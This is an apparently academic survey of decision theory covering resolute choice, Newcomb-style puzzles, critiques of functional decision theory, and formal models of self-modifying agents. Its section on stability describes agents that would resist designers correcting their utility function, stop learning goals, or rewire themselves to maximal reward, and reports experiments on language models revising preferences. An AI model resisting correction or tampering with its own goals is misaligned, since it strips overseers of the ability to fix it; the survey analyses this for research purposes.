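In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent evaluates whole plans. A "sophisticated" agent foresees what she will want later and considers only plans that she would then be willing to follow. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently if she reached the later choice without a plan. McClennen defends resoluteness by arguing that resolute agents can do better than sophisticated ones at every stage, by their own preferences.

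Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines two kinds of argument that rational agents can be resolute. The first is that it may be rational not to reopen a settled question, in which case the agent never compares her plan with the alternatives. The second evaluates ways of deliberating instead of acts, and defends acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences. The first argument gives little help to someone who has already reopened the question, as an agent faced with a glass of toxin is strongly prompted to do. The second still applies to her, but it has to overcome Parfit's objection.

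Under Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, an act is rational, roughly, if it comes from the disposition that would have been best to adopt at an earlier "critical point", given the information available then. The agent doesn't need to have planned anything. People's dispositions change over their lives, so the critical point can differ from one decision to another, and its timing can change which act is rational. In Newcomb's problem, a critical point before the prediction favours one-boxing, while one after it favours two-boxing.

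In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn tries to reach similar conclusions within CDT. In his version of the toxin puzzle, a scanner checks for the intention before midnight, and the reward is $10,000. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the act of drinking but none for the decision to drink. Nothing in it connects the act with the scanner's reading, so not drinking is best. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that results in an intention. He calls the new graph reflexive because it represents the agent's own deciding.

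If the agent decides only when the glass is in front of her, her decision causes the act but not the reading, and she should decide not to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both. Deciding to drink then brings her the $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, which is a good bargain. Being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so the next day she drinks without thinking about it again.

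Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The philosopher Ellery Eells had assumed that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's intention. An agent who knows her own intention learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself might be the common cause. If the agent had already decided when the predictor observed her, her decision influenced both the prediction and the act, and CDT favours deciding on one box. His graph uses only ordinary causal arrows, none of which runs backwards in time.

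He draws the contrast by changing the smoking lesion problem. He agrees that in the original version a person may as well smoke. But if the *desire* to smoke caused the cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking, she would have reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

The difficulty is that people in Newcomb's problem may first hear of the predictor when the boxes are in front of them. Spohn suggests that such a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she held before anyone asked. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The suggestion can't cover a prediction made before she was born, when she had no commitments. It also gives little guidance to someone who discovers that she has been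 a two-boxer all along, because deciding differently now would be too late to influence the prediction.

The table applies each view to the hitchhiker after he has arrived in town.

| View | What it evaluates | As of when | Is paying rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | The commitment, then whether keeping it beats never having made it | When he made it, with a check when he acts | Yes |
| Parfit | The disposition and the act, separately | Each at its own time | No |
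| McClennen | The plan | When he adopted it | Yes, if he resolved to pay |
| Fisher | The disposition | The critical point | Yes, if that point came before the driver judged him |
| Spohn | The decision, with everything it causes | When he became decided | Yes, if that was before the driver judged him |

A fully committed person may have nothing left to decide. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent who knew about the predictor in time would bind herself to taking one box. When she reaches the boxes, she executes this plan like an automaton, without *deciding* to take one box. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box. The same could hold for Spohn's drinker, who empties the glass without further thought. If so, her success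 shows that it was rational to become decided, but not what she should do if she stops to think.

### Bomb

The hardest test for these views is an agent who never committed herself and can see exactly what she would lose by acting as though she had. MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes such an agent. She must take one of two open boxes. If she takes Left, which contains a bomb, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100.

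A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out whether she would take the Left or Right box. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor, whose failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, wrote in a note that the simulation had taken Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so her choice can't affect her reputation or help her in later dealings.

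Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her algorithm's output were Left, the simulation's output would have been Left too, and the box would be empty.

The policy of taking Left isn't reckless if one judges it before the prediction. Let *V* be the value of survival in dollars, and let *ε* be the predictor's error rate. An agent who would take Left loses *V* with probability *ε* and otherwise loses nothing. An agent who would take Right loses $100. The two policies tie when

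$$\varepsilon V = \$100, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{\$100}{10^{-24}} = \$10^{26}$$

If an agent who would pay on seeing a bomb can take Left for free when it is empty, the value of survival at which the two policies are equally good falls by only $100. A person who would accept a one in a billion chance of death to save $100 values her survival at no more than $100 billion, so the Left policy is far better for her ex ante. With less accurate predictors, the policies are equally good at a much lower value of survival.

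| Predictor's error rate | Value of survival at which the policies tie |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About $10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | About $100 trillion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | About $10²⁶ |

Someone who values her survival at $50 million should therefore adopt the Right policy if the predictor errs once in 100,000 times, even if she chooses between policies and ignores what she sees. Policy selection requires the fatal act only when the predictor is almost infallible, and an agent with the Left policy is then extremely unlikely to face the bomb.

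### What taking Left violates

MacAskill thinks Bomb refutes FDT because FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would bring her should take the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need expected utility theory to make this choice, since she has no uncertainty to average over. He expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything empirical. He answers that a person is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

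Ben Garfinkel's principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it is not rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. Taking Left violates this too. The two principles may differ in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply there, because the agent doesn't know what is in the closed box. But one-boxing leaves her $1,000 worse off than two-boxing would, whatever the box contains, so it violates "Don't Make Things Worse" on a broad reading. An evidentialist can accept Guaranteed Payoffs but has to reject Garfinkel's principle on that reading.

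Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker to pay, since he is certain that he is safe and that paying would cost him $1,000. It can even keep an agent from profiting from a bet at good odds. Suppose a reliable predictor offers to toss a fair coin, and the agent wins $2 or loses $1. Nobody enforces the bet, and the predictor will pay only if she foresees that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay expects to gain 50 cents, but one who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor won't pay when that agent wins.

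Rob Bensinger made this point against Garfinkel's principle, arguing that a general policy of never making things worse makes things worse. Garfinkel replied that this only restates the claim that R_CDT is self-effacing, which he accepted. Both principles are claims about acts and do not imply that agents who follow them will do well. Their appeal comes from cases such as Bomb, where the agent has nothing left to gain from having been a different sort of person.

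MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and a commenter on his critique noted that this matters. If the simulation saw an empty box, it would have taken Left, so a real bomb means that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes. UDT then recommends Right as well. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about herself, whichever she is, will take Right, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses, while a real person who takes Left burns. UDT can't represent such selfish values, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

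Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter answered that she might say she had made no such commitment, and admitted having no response to that unless her selfish values were somehow mistaken. The second agreed that taking Right would then be rational.

Suppose the agent instead cares about the real person's fate, whichever of the two she is. If she reasons causally about where she might be, as in the simulation argument for one-boxing, she can settle on either box. If she expects to take Left, a real agent with her policy would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Switching to Right would put a bomb in front of a real person who is going to take Left. If she expects to take Right, the real agent almost always sees a bomb too, so she is equally likely to be the real agent or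 the simulation. Right then looks better as long as burning is worse than losing $200. So if she is unsure whether she is a simulation, she may take Left but doesn't have to. And if she is certain of the consequences of her acts, as MacAskill stipulates, she can't think she might be the simulation.

### How agents come to face the bomb

In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski denies that FDT's advice in Bomb is bizarre. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified process that puts agents into it. He calls this process the construction and judges agents by how well they deal with it. In Bomb, the construction includes the prediction and its error rate. An agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right unless the predictor errs, which happens only once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compares an agent who complains about the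 bomb to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

He also puts the point in terms of single-player games with several choice points. One can look for the strategy that is best for the whole game, or also require it to be best from each choice point onwards. CDT keeps this further requirement, while UDT drops it. Seen this way, the dispute over Bomb doesn't depend on FDT's unusual claims about what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output.

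Demski is right that the scene alone doesn't determine a policy's value. If the predictor had put a bomb in Left for everyone and written the same note, no policy could have kept the bomb out, and UDT would recommend Right. Unlike UDT, CDT and EDT treat the two situations as the same choice between $100 and death.

The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. His money is already gone, whereas the agent in Bomb can still avoid her loss by paying $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost an unenforceable bet and wonders whether to pay. The hitchhiker faces the same question. The construction shows why it was good to be someone who would take Left, and Demski's standard rests on the assumption that agents should still act on that basis after seeing the bomb.

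### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT with a milder case. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing like this will happen again. The blackmailer is a very good but fallible predictor of who will pay. FDT still recommends refusing to pay. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

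Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. If he follows CDT instead, he has no children and a much better life.

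This case also raises a difficulty for the idea of acting as one would have committed to act. The man couldn't have committed himself before his father's choice, because he didn't exist. An advocate would have to say what an idealised version of him would have chosen from a standpoint he never occupied. UDT can do this if his prior leaves open whether he exists, but the commitment would then be one that no person could make.

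Schwarz proposes that we can also build agents who resist blackmail by changing what they want. If a victim is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in, refusing is the best act by his own values, and CDT recommends it. A hitchhiker who would be ashamed to cheat the driver may likewise have enough reason to pay. This makes the useful disposition and the rational act agree, but only by changing the payoffs, so it doesn't help someone who cares about nothing except the money.

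In a later post on binding, Schwarz considers people who commit to one-boxing without knowing whether they will ever meet the predictor. He reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidentialists. They argued that committing to one box would probably lead the predictor to put in the million, and many came to accept the same reasoning about transparent boxes, where EDT recommends taking both. Schwarz replies with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can again take an opaque box, or that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. This time a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb problem. She puts a million in the opaque box if the agent would take two boxes there, and nothing if the agent would take one.

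Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because this choice doesn't affect what is in them. The table shows what people earn if the predictions are always right.

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Earnings in Newcomb's problem | Earnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A person who is equally likely to face either problem expects $500,500 with the one-boxing disposition and $501,000 with the two-boxing disposition. One-boxing is the better disposition only if the original problem is more than about 1.001 times as likely as the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is, and therefore no general argument for committing oneself to one-boxing.

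A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that people often face choices like Newcomb's problem, because others judge their character when deciding whether to trust them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, and it would give a causal agent a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so such cases may not be Newcomb problems once we count everything they value.

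Newcomb's Revenge counts as unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz finds it completely analogous to the original Newcomb's Problem, since each demon rewards a disposition. However, the predictor in the original problem responds to the choice the agent now faces. This difference matters to someone who thinks an accurate forecast of a choice gives a reason for making it, which a two-boxer denies.

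The case is less of a problem for an agent that picks a single policy to cover every situation it might meet. It would consider how its Newcomb policy affects its earnings in the Revenge, and it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it thought the Revenge likely enough. What it should do in Newcomb's problem would then depend partly on its prior credence in demons it may never meet.

### Commitment theory

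Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes to end the dispute by dividing the subject in two. Decision theory would still study which acts are rational, and the debate over CDT and EDT could continue there. A separate "commitment theory" would study when people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. Schmied does not hold this view himself, but thinks it would make FDT's advice easier to accept.

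Schmied begins with blackmail by a good predictor, where everyone agrees that it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing. Nobody can foresee every such situation, so he suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment". When his hitchhiker reaches a cash machine, the hitchhiker thinks that paying is obviously irrational but can't imagine doing anything else.

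Schmied contrasts this with MacAskill's global CDT, which evaluates dispositions as well as acts. Schmied thinks global CDT fails when someone first hears of Counterfactual Mugging after the coin has landed tails. She formed no disposition for this case earlier, and if she evaluates her dispositions now, the chance of heads no longer counts. Under the great commitment, she would work out which commitment would have been best before the toss, and so she would pay.

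He also rewrites Bomb to remove the ambiguity about the simulation. In his version, both boxes are transparent, the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and Right holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. His agent weeps, reaches for Right, finds that she can't take it, and takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied considers such a commitment possible, much as people can make themselves get up early by resolving the night before to do so. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake.

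The story leaves open what the commitment does to the agent. If she can't take Right, she is like Schwarz's bound agent and has no decision to make. If she could take it but would hate herself afterwards, the commitment has changed her values, and under CDT she would weigh that hatred against burning to death. If she could take it without hating herself, she still needs a reason not to take it, and commitment theory by design leaves the question of rational action to CDT or EDT.

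Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but for a causal agent this is true only where later predictions depend on the commitment. If a counterfactual mugger has already seen tails and asks for $100, committing to pay costs $100 and gains nothing, even if committing earlier would have been good. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, and if she died before the agent made the commitment, it couldn't have influenced her either. An agent that committed itself only where this had good effects would become Son-of-CDT. Schmied thinks the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for the great commitment to differ in practice from adopting FDT.

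Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected in a comment on Schmied's post that this concedes the dispute over the word "rational". Dai cares more about getting that concept right than about making particular recommendations palatable, and said he has little idea what LessWrong's decision theories concretely recommend. He admitted he was confused about what "rational" means, but he thinks it is a core part of what people should do. He sees no sense in conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational when nobody has yet ruled out a more elegant account, on which they should do what is rational at all times.

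Schmied replied that he meant the framing mainly to start conversations, since it can help to agree on smaller claims before arguing about the deepest ones. He then suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. This concedes less than calling the committed act irrational. But in Bomb the two facets favour different boxes, and the agent can take only one, so she would still need to know which facet to follow.

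## Models in which an action also sets the agent's next policy

A mathematical model has to specify what a commitment does to the agent who makes it, which arguments about commitment often leave unspecified. In the standard model from artificial intelligence, the agent performs an action at each step, and the environment then returns a percept, which is everything the agent observes at that step. The actions and percepts so far make up the history, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected utility over histories.

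The usual model keeps the agent separate from its environment, which depends on the agent only through its actions. This suits a chess program, but it rules out Newcomb's predictor. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore adds a state that is hidden from the agent and may influence both its actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the closed box is full. The agent has beliefs about the hidden state, its future percepts and its own future actions. These beliefs must give every action a probability above zero, because the agent can't condition on an action it is certain not to take.

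### Why evidential decision theory splits in two

The agent values a policy *π* recursively. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is the action that *π* picks after it, the value is

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{e} \Pr(e)\,\big[u(e) + V^{\pi}(hae)\big]$$

Here *u*(*e*) is the utility of the next percept, and the last term is the value of continuing from the longer history. The agent counts utility only up to a fixed final step. The theories give different values for Pr(*e*), the probability of the next percept, because they use different evidence about the hidden state.

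| Theory | What the agent treats as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Sequential CDT | The history |
| Action-evidential decision theory | The history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential decision theory | The history and the whole policy from now on |

When an agent makes only one choice, its next action is its whole policy, so the two evidential theories agree. Over several steps, an evidential agent has to decide whether its planned later actions are also evidence about the current state of the world. A CDT agent doesn't face this question because it intervenes on its actions, which therefore give it no evidence about the hidden state. Its later actions also can't cause earlier percepts. Everitt and colleagues prove that a CDT agent makes the same prediction whether it intervenes on its next action or on every action in its policy.

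A policy-evidential agent can adopt only policies that it would still want to follow at each later step. Without this restriction, the agent might seem able to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. The restriction prevents this because the improbable action would usually not be the best one once it rains.

### Paying not to look in the box

In a version of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb with Looking, the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. The agent starts with even odds that the box is full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The table gives the value of three policies.

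| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

As with transparent boxes, all three agents would take both boxes after looking. The action-evidential agent predicts this, but it doesn't treat its later choice as evidence when deciding whether to look. It therefore keeps even odds that the closed box is full and values looking at $501,000. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the closed box is empty.

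Both evidential agents prefer not to look, but they would pay different amounts to keep the box shut. If that cost $600,000, not looking and taking one box would be worth a net $390,000. The policy-evidential agent would pay, since it expects only $11,000 from looking, but the action-evidential agent would look.

CDT's even odds also affect how much a CDT agent will pay for a commitment. In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A CDT agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without. It would pay at most $499,000 for the contract. If it took into account that it will take both boxes unless it signs, it would expect only $11,000 from refusing and would pay up to $989,000. Evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect to take one box anyway.

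### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues use a different example in which the evidential theories lead to different choices. A parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, and the illness reduces its utility by 10 units. Seeing a doctor removes the parasite but reduces utility by 4 units. If the agent skips the doctor, it will certainly meet a kitten if healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so both kinds of evidential agent would choose not to pet it.

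For an action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence of health. It sees a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean that it is infected. If it does meet a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of being infected is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times \left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) \approx -4.3$$

and the agent pays 4 for the doctor. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave any kitten alone as a sign of health before it has met one. This lowers the chance of meeting no kitten to 10/31 and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so the agent stays at home. As in the smoking lesion problem, the agent acts on good news about itself that its action does nothing to bring about.

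The result depends on the formal model giving the agent a second choice even when no kitten appears. This choice has no effect, but the policy-evidential agent still conditions on it. Infected agents pick each option with equal probability, so conditioning on one option halves the weight of the cases with no kitten. If the model omitted the choice in those cases, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor.

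The difficulty arises because the paper defines conditioning on a policy as ruling out histories that conflict with it. An agent that never meets a kitten can't break a plan about kittens, so such a plan doesn't rule out histories without a kitten, and in this example those all involve infection. If the agent could instead condition on being the sort that *would* leave a kitten alone, its chance of infection would be 20%, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. So the informal idea of treating one's whole policy as evidence gives the paper's verdict, but the formal definition gives it only because of the idle choice.

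The distinction also arises for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and reasons as if it stood outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called Joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together. It is an action-evidential agent, because taking an action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it, but it doesn't condition on what it intends to do later. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, Joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in an environment where each percept copies the agent's last action. They don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes another class of models, designed to let an agent's hypotheses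 include agents like itself.

### An action with two parts

None of these agents can rewrite itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds this ability by splitting each action into two parts: what the agent does to the world, such as moving a chess piece, and the policy it will use at the next step. An agent that doesn't want to change picks its current policy again. In a second version, the agent picks its next utility function instead, and its next policy is the best one according to that function.

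A program that learns from experience by a fixed rule doesn't count as modifying itself, since the rule was part of its policy from the start. The agent can choose only a policy that has a name, such as a program that implements it, because there are always more policies than names.

To choose well, the agent must put a value on both parts of an action together. If *h′* is the history after the action and the next percept, that value has the form

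$$Q(h, a) = E\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes the agent care less about later steps. The formula leaves open whether *u* is the agent's current utility function or the one it is about to adopt, and whether *π* is its current policy or the next one. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they fill these gaps.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to act in future | Attitude to self-modification |
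|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either, with the same result | Wants to change its utility function |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The new one | Makes only harmless changes |

Separate theorems cover hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by adopting a utility function that assigns maximum utility to everything, whatever it then does in the world. An ignorant agent expects to go on acting as it does now, so it assigns the same value to an action whichever next policy the action sets, and it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts optimally by its original utility function.

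The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a next policy that would choose badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so adopting this policy lowers the expected utility of its present action, and the agent can do better by keeping its current policy. The next policy must therefore choose well after every percept. The same argument then applies to the policy after that.

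### Three agents play the last moves of a game

A two-step game shows how the three agents differ. A chess-playing agent has two moves left, and its utility function, "win", gives 1 at the end of a won game and 0 otherwise. The first move doesn't affect the result, but while making it, the agent can use a bug in the software to choose the utility function it will have from then on. It can keep "win", switch to "content", which gives 1 at every step whatever happens, or switch to "lose", which gives 1 at the end of a lost game. On the second move, it can choose to win or lose. With "content", it picks at random and wins half the time. The table leaves out discounting.

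| Utility function chosen | Value to the hedonistic agent | Value to the ignorant agent | Value to the realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lose | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent scores both steps with the new function, so it makes itself content. The realistic agent scores them with the old function and foresees how its next self will play, so it keeps "win". The ignorant agent assumes that it will play to win whichever option it chooses, so it sees no difference between them. If it breaks ties by taking the last item on a list, it turns itself into an agent that tries to lose.

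### What the stability result assumes

The theorem about realistic agents strengthens a result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard proved that an agent that would modify itself only for a strict gain never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that it still makes no harmful change. Their result covers only situations the agent reaches, so a policy it adopts may contain bad instructions for situations that never come up.

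Stability can be a problem. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they built the agent to learn its goals over time, it will want to stop learning, because it judges a changed goal by its present one and rates it worse.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's choices are perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose first choice may fall short of the best by up to *ε*. A loss at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) as much when the agent looks ahead from step 1. The agent can therefore adopt a policy that will lose as much as

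$$\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}}$$

at step *t*, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is everything there is to gain. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.1, an error worth 1% of the maximum at the start could grow to the whole of it in about 45 steps. This is a worst case, and they don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals don't deteriorate in this way, because they never adopt a policy that looks worse to them.

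### An environment that reads the policy

Both papers on self-modification assume that the agent's percepts depend on what it does in the world and not on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are somewhat protected. But it excludes the predictors and blackmailers who make self-modification attractive to a CDT agent.

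Suppose a predictor reads the policy that a realistic agent selects at step 1 and fills the closed box accordingly before step 2. The agent selects a one-boxing policy, for the same reason a CDT agent rewrites itself before the prediction. At step 2, taking both boxes is better by the agent's original way of valuing actions, but its new policy is to take only one. The theorem rules this out, so the stability result fails once the environment can read the policy.

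If the agent can choose its next policy directly, it still wants money throughout and changes only how it decides. If it can change only its utility function, it has to start caring about something besides money, because an agent that cared only about money would take both boxes at step 2. It might, for instance, acquire a strong dislike of taking the second box. So a realistic agent can have a good reason to change its goals if someone else responds to them.

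The theorem holds again if the predictor read the agent's policy before step 1. The agent then keeps its policy and takes both boxes, as Son-of-CDT does with old predictions. This model has no hidden state through which a choice could be evidence of what the predictor had read, so it can't represent an evidential agent that treats its choice that way.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent in situations that never occurred. One of them runs the copy as if all the agent's rewards so far had been zero. In a version of Newcomb's problem built this way, the optimal strategy is to take one box.

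### Whether language models revise their preferences

The agents in these theorems have explicit utility functions, which language models lack. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) nevertheless looked for early signs that language models might revise their own goals. They reason that a capable agent must notice when a plan is failing and "step back" to reconsider it. An ideal agent would step back exactly when reconsidering part of its plan would change what it does next. If its highest goals would not survive reconsideration, this habit would eventually lead it to drop them.

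In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were told to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They were interrupted at intervals and asked whether they should change their approach. An ideal agent would answer yes when it was about to switch and no at all other times. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

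This is weak evidence. Different wordings of the question gave noticeably different answers, and the team picked one arbitrarily. They also intended to use only equations that can't be factored, but both equations printed in the paper, 5*x*² − 50*x* + 125 = 0 and 2*x*² − 32*x* + 78 = 0, can be. GPT-3.5-turbo had already found the correct roots of the second equation when it recommended trying something else.

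Another experiment tested whether models adapt to new information. The models repeatedly chose among three levers whose payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three GPT-4 models consistently outperformed the others, and no model came close to always pulling the best lever.

The experiment closest to self-modification used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, the researchers asked a model which card it preferred in every pair. They then looked for cyclic preferences, which money pumps exploit, and asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycles. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

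Lucassen and colleagues take this to suggest that more advanced models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences after examining them, and so more likely to become misaligned if their alignment is unstable. Going from cards to alignment is a large step, because a player wants a card only to help win the game. Removing a cycle therefore corrects a mistake about means without changing the goal. A realistic agent would also correct the mistake and keep its goal. In addition, GPT-4 only answered a question about changing its preferences, and its answer didn't alter how it would choose next.

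Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer studies measure other kinds of stability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly in all seven languages tested. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that prompting and similar methods generally reversed a model's political preferences less often if the model had a clear leaning after the first stage of post-training than if it had started out neutral.

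*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found a contrary result on one measure, the sure amount a model considers as good as a gamble. Across fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, these amounts generally became less stable from one generation to the next when the researchers varied details that shouldn't matter, though larger models within a generation were more stable. A model may therefore be consistent about which tasks it prefers but inconsistent about risk. None of these four studies asked models to examine a preference and decide whether to keep it.

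## Approving a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can change its policy safely because it works out what the new policy would do after every percept. An agent can't do this if its successor is more capable than it is. Suppose a programmer writes a chess program that plays better than she does. She can't predict all its moves, because if she could, she would play just as well herself. Any reason she has to expect it to win must come from how it chooses its moves.

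She therefore adopts a way of deciding without choosing the acts it will lead to. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts an agent that seeks permission to perform a particular action with one that seeks general permission to delegate. To delegate, the agent has to affirm in advance that any judgement its successor might make will be correct. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which requires a result about when one agent can trust another to allow for cases where the trusting agent can't predict what the other will do.

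The problem also arises with successors that aren't much more capable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world has to treat itself, and any later version of itself, as another physical thing. The agent's model of the world also has to fit inside that world, so the model can't include every detail.

### Acting only on proof

An agent might approve a successor only if it can prove that doing so is safe. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. As he explains in his survey *2006* (2007), the program starts with a utility function and axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what is known about its environment. A proof searcher tries pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that switching to the new program would increase utility.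 The new program may even lack a proof searcher. Schmidhuber claims that such a rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to search for other rewrites. But the machine cannot make an improvement that it cannot prove useful.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simpler agent of this kind. It has a fallback policy *f*, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. After an observation *o*, the suggester may propose an act *a* together with a proof, in some formal system *T*, that

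$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, f(o))$$

The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent does *a*; otherwise it does what *f* prescribes. Even without knowing what the suggester will propose, the designer can see that the agent will never do worse than the fallback, provided that *T* is sound (proves only true statements).

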